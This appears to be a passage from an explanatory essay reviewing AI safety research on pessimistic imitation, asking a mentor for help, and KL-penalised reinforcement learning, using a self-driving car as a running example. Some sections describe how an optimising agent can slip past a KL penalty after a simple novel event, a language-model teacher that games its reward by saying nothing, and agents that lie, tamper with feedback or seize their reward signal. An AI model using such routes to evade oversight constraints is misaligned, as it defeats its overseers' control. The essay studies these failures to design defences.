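With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this is roughly a thousand queries, whereas a rate of 1/w could mean a million. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for demonstrators who don't act at random, and guessed that random ones would require (ε/δ)² queries. But he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make both numbers of queries impractically large. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure ε/δ.

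Koen Holtman gave an example of how the imitator can fail when α is too large. With 10¹⁰ equally weighted models and an α of 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, and the probability that the true model is among them is one in a million. If the true model is left out and the models in the top set all deviate at once, the imitator follows them without asking. In Holtman's version, the deviation kills the demonstrator, so later queries go unanswered. The example shows that a badly chosen α removes the protection without warning. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which gives no guarantee when α is larger than w.

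Other commenters doubted how far the result applies to real training. Evan Hubinger first objected that the post avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah answered that the paper uses Bayesian updating to select models, and that the selected models can still have goals of their own. Hubinger withdrew the objection but kept a narrower one, that neural network training usually produces one model rather than a ranked list of plausible ones. Kosoy suggested training several networks and checking whether they agree, but Hubinger pointed out that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik also raised the possibility of shared errors. Cohen agreed, and claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

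The narrower objection seems right. Agreement among models is reassuring only if one of them is correct, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. Disagreement is still a useful signal in practice. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Menda and others in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and became more robust, though these experiments took place in environments that restart.

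### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Later work replaces the list of weighted models with a measure of distance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference, because it needs a prior that contains the truth or a good approximation, and because computing the posterior is often intractable. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who serves as the demonstrator. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and the agent aims to do almost as well as the mentor.

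To learn anything about inputs at which it didn't ask, the agent relies on *local generalisation*. If μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′ and some constant L. What the mentor does in one situation is thus nearly as safe in a similar one. If the driver stops for a pedestrian half a metre from the kerb, stopping should also be about right for one at 60 centimetres.

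This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose share of steps spent asking tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some problems, although the mentor never would. Their construction divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action carries only a small risk, but these risks accumulate. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten and is wrong in about half of those. It takes about 450,000 wrong steps with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

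The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is not too flexible, by a measure from learning theory. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm on the mentor's answers and follows its suggestion only if the mentor has chosen the same action at a nearby input. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps at which it asks both tend to zero.

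Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to tasks in which actions can permanently change later states and the agent also has to earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. This is a stricter test than in many earlier results, which compared the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent had reached, so an agent could count as successful after a disaster if no action could help any more. In the new result, both the shortfall in reward and the number of queries grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

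The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound on the share of steps with a query falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the 2025 bound as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one dimension, the older bound falls to 10 per cent after a million steps and the newer one after 10,000. With ten dimensions, they need 10⁴² and 10²² steps. These guarantees are hardly more practical than those of Cohen and colleagues, and they still assume that the mentor's policy is in a class the designers know.

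The two approaches fail in different situations, though. If all the plausible models happen to agree about vans, a car with a list of models drives past its first parked van without asking the driver. A car that measures distance asks, because it has never consulted the driver in a situation like this one. But it relies on a good description of the situation, and if that description leaves out cyclists, the car won't ask about them.

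## Pessimistic imitation as a limit on a reward-seeking agent

Imitation can also restrain a system that pursues another goal. Suppose the designers of the car at the crossing reward it for quick journeys. They hope it will find better routes than the driver did, but a car rewarded only for speed has no reason to stop for pedestrians. The designers can't list everything the reward leaves out, so they also penalise the car for behaving unlike the driver.

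### A penalty for straying

Developers of language models use the same method. They train a *base policy* to predict what people write, then train the model further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that all leading language models of the time worked this way. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy π₀:

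KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). This is 0.7 nats for an action with probability 1/2, 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million action, and infinite for an action that the base policy never takes. The divergence of a sequence of actions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

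An agent that maximises its expected reward minus c times the divergence ends up with the policy

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( R(a) / c ),

where R(a) is the reward for action a. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose the base policy drives past a waiting pedestrian once in a thousand times, and driving on earns 1 more than stopping. With c = 0.5, the agent drives on 0.7 per cent of the time, but with c = 0.1 it does so 96 per cent of the time. Only an action with probability zero under the base policy is excluded whatever the reward.

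Some other measures of closeness protect less. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the driver never passes a waiting pedestrian, a limit of 0.01 on this distance still lets the car pass one with probability 0.01. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base policy is the demonstrator's own.

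### Close to the imitation but far from the demonstrator

The designers have only an imitation of the driver's policy, and a policy can be close to a good imitation without being close to the demonstrator's policy. Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper shows this with an example involving a coin.

Suppose the demonstrator is a coin that always lands tails, and an imitator with limited data gives heads a probability of 0.005. The divergence of the true coin from the imitation is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, but its divergence from the true coin is infinite because it sometimes produces heads, which the true coin never does.

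Training an imitator makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitation) small, but the designers want KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) to be small. The coin might not worry them if the agent merely copies the imitation, since such an agent will rarely produce heads. But an agent rewarded for heads has a reason to produce them more often.

### What an open-minded imitator can't rule out

Theorem 1 concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program capable of producing the demonstrator's actions. A program n bits long has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the imitator averages the programs' predictions, weighting each by its program's posterior. This scheme, *Solomonoff induction*, needs unlimited computing power, so it is only a model of very careful prediction.

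Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first appearance of a parked van. The proof constructs a policy that scores highly after E and incurs a small penalty.

1. For every program on the list, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward. The second program needs only a fixed number of extra bits, Δ.
2. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
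3. Before E, the two programs make the same predictions, so no recording can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. When E happens, reward-seeking programs therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward-seeking policy gives it.
5. An agent that adopts this policy has a divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, over the whole of its remaining life.

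The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward to be maximised, and d is a constant for the code that plans and applies Bayes' rule. The agent can aim for any score v below the highest possible. The term K(vξ) is the cost of specifying v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. This product can be a minute number, but the agent can round it if it accepts a slightly lower score, and a rounded number takes few bits to write down. (In nats, the limit is 0.69Δ. The theorem as printed has Δ/0.69, which is also true but about twice as large.)

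If Δ were 300 bits, the agent could pursue its reward for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about 208 nats, or 0.0002 nats per action over a million actions. If the demonstrator would never behave this way, the divergence from her true policy is infinite.

The agent also doesn't have to depart from the base policy before E. It can copy that policy at no penalty until something simple and new happens, then use its whole allowance. More recordings hardly help, because simple new events keep occurring. Reaching step one trillion is a new event, and it takes barely more code to describe than reaching step one million. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity (Proposition 2).

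The theorem gives only an upper bound on the penalty, so it doesn't show that every tight limit fails. Code for a planner probably takes hundreds of bits, so an allowance of 20 nats, or about 29 bits, might well exclude it. The argument for danger also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The theorem doesn't establish this assumption, which Cohen and colleagues support with earlier theoretical work.

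### A teacher that says nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, without further training for reward, served as the base policy and played the student. Another program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings over a conversation of 256 tokens, or pieces of text.

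With the usual fixed penalty per token, the teacher either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network whose total divergence over a conversation can't exceed a set limit. They trained three teachers with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

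The teachers with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for teachers to change the spacing or ensure that replies stayed empty, but these teachers moved towards silence with moderate success. Both groups used much of their budget on the first few replies, because the base policy predicts more silence once a conversation contains several empty replies.

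GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 20 nats | base policy, 88.7% | base policy, 96.0% |
| Base policy against 10 nats | base policy, 84.7% | base policy, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same. This halved the budget per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

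Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If so, the agent is further from real teachers than from the imitation of them, as the theory predicts. But they guessed this frequency rather than counting it in the training data. The experiment shows clearly that an agent can diverge from the imitation once to switch to a simple behaviour, then continue with little further divergence. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the behaviour was simple because it was optimal, which the theorem requires.

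A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal. That would probably catch a silent teacher, but an imperfect model would write the summary, and an optimiser could exploit that model.

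Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later published the work at a conference under the same title and with the same central claims. They said that current systems were too weak to fully show the theorised failure.

### The lowest plausible probability as the base

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the averaging imitator with their earlier pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in its top set. Suppose one model, with 99 per cent of the posterior weight, gives the driver a 0.3 probability of driving on beside the van, and another, with the remaining 1 per cent, gives this action a probability of one in a million. The average is 0.297, so an agent that always drives on has a divergence of 1.2 nats from the averaging imitator. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is 13.8 nats, provided the top set includes the second model.

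Let μ be the demonstrator's true policy and ν the pessimistic imitation. If μ is in the top set, ν never gives an action a higher probability than μ does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so for every policy π,

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

It follows that any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitation is also within b nats of the demonstrator (Theorem 4). The programs that switch to reward-seeking after a new event are still on the list, but they can now only lower an action's probability. Like the imitator's own guarantees, the theorem assumes that the true model is on the list and stays in the top set.

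The budget still has to be small. If the driver would cause a particular disaster with probability 2 in a billion, a budget of 20 nats lets the agent cause it with near certainty, even when the base policy is the driver herself. The theorem guarantees that the budget limits the agent's divergence from the demonstrator, as the designers intended, so no finite budget lets the agent do something the demonstrator would never do.

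The agent must also be allowed not to act. When the models assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than 1, so no policy that always picks an action can match them. In the earlier example, where the lowest probabilities are 0.6 for stopping and 0.1 for driving on, such a policy has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, per step. Fifty-six such steps would use up a 20-nat budget without any gain in reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose and, ideally, ask the demonstrator. They suggest giving interrupted tasks a reward of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows. They find it encouraging that the imitator's query probability tends to zero, but they don't prove the same for an optimiser constrained by the imitator.

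Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is intractable as it stands, so they couldn't test it. An ensemble of models might approximate the top set, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Nobody seems to have published an experiment with a pessimistic base policy since.

They also accept that any such restraint may limit what a very capable system can do. A reader on LessWrong made the stronger claim that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide in a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader doubted this, because people can recognise that a game of chess is won or that malaria is cured even if they would never have taken the same steps. The objection seems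 right for tasks whose outcome people can check, though checking the outcome doesn't show that the steps were harmless.

### Assuming the worst about the world

An agent that is pessimistic about the consequences of its actions, rather than about the demonstrator, can take actions she would never take. The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 keeps a list of *world-models*, which predict observations and rewards from the history so far. At each step it selects models, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.

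Suppose the car has three models of what happens beside the van:

| World-model | Weight | Reward for driving on | Reward for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is behind the van | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Somebody steps out and the car brakes in time | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Somebody steps out and the car hits them | 0.01 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β at 0.95, the car considers only the first two models and drives on, because the lowest reward either one predicts for driving on is 0.9. With β at 0.995, it must also consider the third, so it stops.

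Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor who can act for it. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, with more probable models more likely to be drawn, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if this amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

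Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step and heads gives twice the reward of tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, whereas an imitator would learn to choose each equally often.

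The safety result covers any event E that is not too hard to compute. Consider a world-model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, and the agent does something else or defers. The averaging imitator failed because the same construction, a model that fits the past and switches at E, had the opposite effect and let the optimiser seek reward with little penalty.

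If w_E is the prior weight of the switching model, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w_E.

The designers only have to bound the computation needed to recognise the disaster, not define it. But if the switching model has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³². The agent then has to plan for nearly every model on its list. As with the imitator, an initial period in which the mentor acts alone would help, because it would raise the weights of both the true model and the switching model.

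The guarantee also covers only the action that triggers the event, not earlier actions that lead to it. In the coin example, an observer who tests the coin will eventually be 99 per cent certain that it isn't fair, whatever β is. With a high β, the mentor rather than the agent will probably choose the toss that convinces the observer, but the agent's earlier choices will have brought the observer close to that level of certainty. In a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen noted that "taking an action that eventually causes E" is also an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the theorem allows for.

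Cohen also doubted in the post that the agent would be useful at a clearly safe level of pessimism. Rohin Shah added in a comment that it might end up always deferring. The theorem rules this out in the long run for any β below 1, but it doesn't specify how long that takes.

### Handcuffs in place of a worst case

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer agent whose guarantee includes a rate. The agent maximises its average reward over all its world-models, rather than the minimum. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow for a reward of −L, a large loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent's models imply that a new plan could improve its rewards only slightly but could lead to that loss.

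Suppose L is 1,000, the familiar course earns 0.8 per step, and a new plan would earn 1 per step if it goes well. The agent prefers the familiar course if the new plan has more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of earning −1,000 at every step from then on. It defers to a mentor whenever the best value it can predict is −1 or lower.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn strategies it would never have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its shortfall against its best mentor grows at a rate of about T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. They also prove that its own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does. This safety bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment.

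The random handovers become rare only slowly. At step t, a handover starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, 26 per cent after a billion and 4 per cent after a trillion. Like the 2020 agent, this one assumes that the true environment is among its models, and its average over all models is no easier to compute exactly than the 2020 agent's.

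### When one objection is enough

In the forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen outlines a version of the 2020 agent meant for practical training. An adversary trains a world-model to give the agent as little reward as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best model can. The agent then practises inside that world-model. In effect, the method searches for one damaging model instead of taking the minimum over a long list of models.

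The post applies this design to lying. The designers provide data in which every lie earned the lowest possible reward. One model that fits the data predicts punishment for all lies, and another predicts it only for lies that people notice. The adversary selects the first because it gives the agent less reward. The agent can then learn, by trying subtle lies inside the world-model, that they fail too. Cohen applies the same argument to tampering with feedback, even if the most likely model predicts that successful tampering would go unpunished.

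If a plausible model predicts that an action will be disastrous, the agent refrains only if it has a better option. If one model predicts disaster for driving on and another predicts an equal disaster for stopping, pessimism gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The 2020 agent defers to its mentor when every worst-case value is zero, but a car without a mentor still has to do something. The pessimistic imitator is stricter, because a low probability from one plausible model is enough to penalize an action heavily, whatever the alternatives are.

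A bigger difficulty is ensuring that the adversary's set of models includes one that predicts punishment for every lie. Suppose such a model makes this prediction with 99 per cent confidence, and the data contain a lie that nobody noticed and that earned a good reward. The model's log loss on that example is 4.6 nats. If the adversary can only choose models whose total log loss is within 10 nats of the best model's, three such lies exclude this model, while a model that predicts punishment only for noticed lies incurs no loss on them. The designers therefore need data without such mistakes, or an allowance large enough to absorb them, but a larger allowance also admits more far-fetched models.

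Cohen discusses the same requirement for a program that reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. Some reporters that fit the training labels report the information the system has, while others report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Cohen writes that raising the alarm if any reporter indicates that the diamond is gone works as long as one of them is of the first kind. Cohen and Hutter's informal argument about reward tampering has the same form. An agent that might seize the keyboard on which operators enter its rewards will refrain if reward depends on the operators' satisfaction in one of its plausible models. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation and don't claim that it settles the matter.

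A larger set is more likely to contain the right objection, but it also contains more wrong ones. Cohen proposes making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, for which designers can collect examples, and average over the possibilities about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The car could assume the worst about whether somebody is behind the van and average over how much its passenger minds a delay. This seems a sensible way to make a pessimistic agent useful, but it gives up the main attraction of the 2020 result, which is protection against disasters that nobody thought to list.
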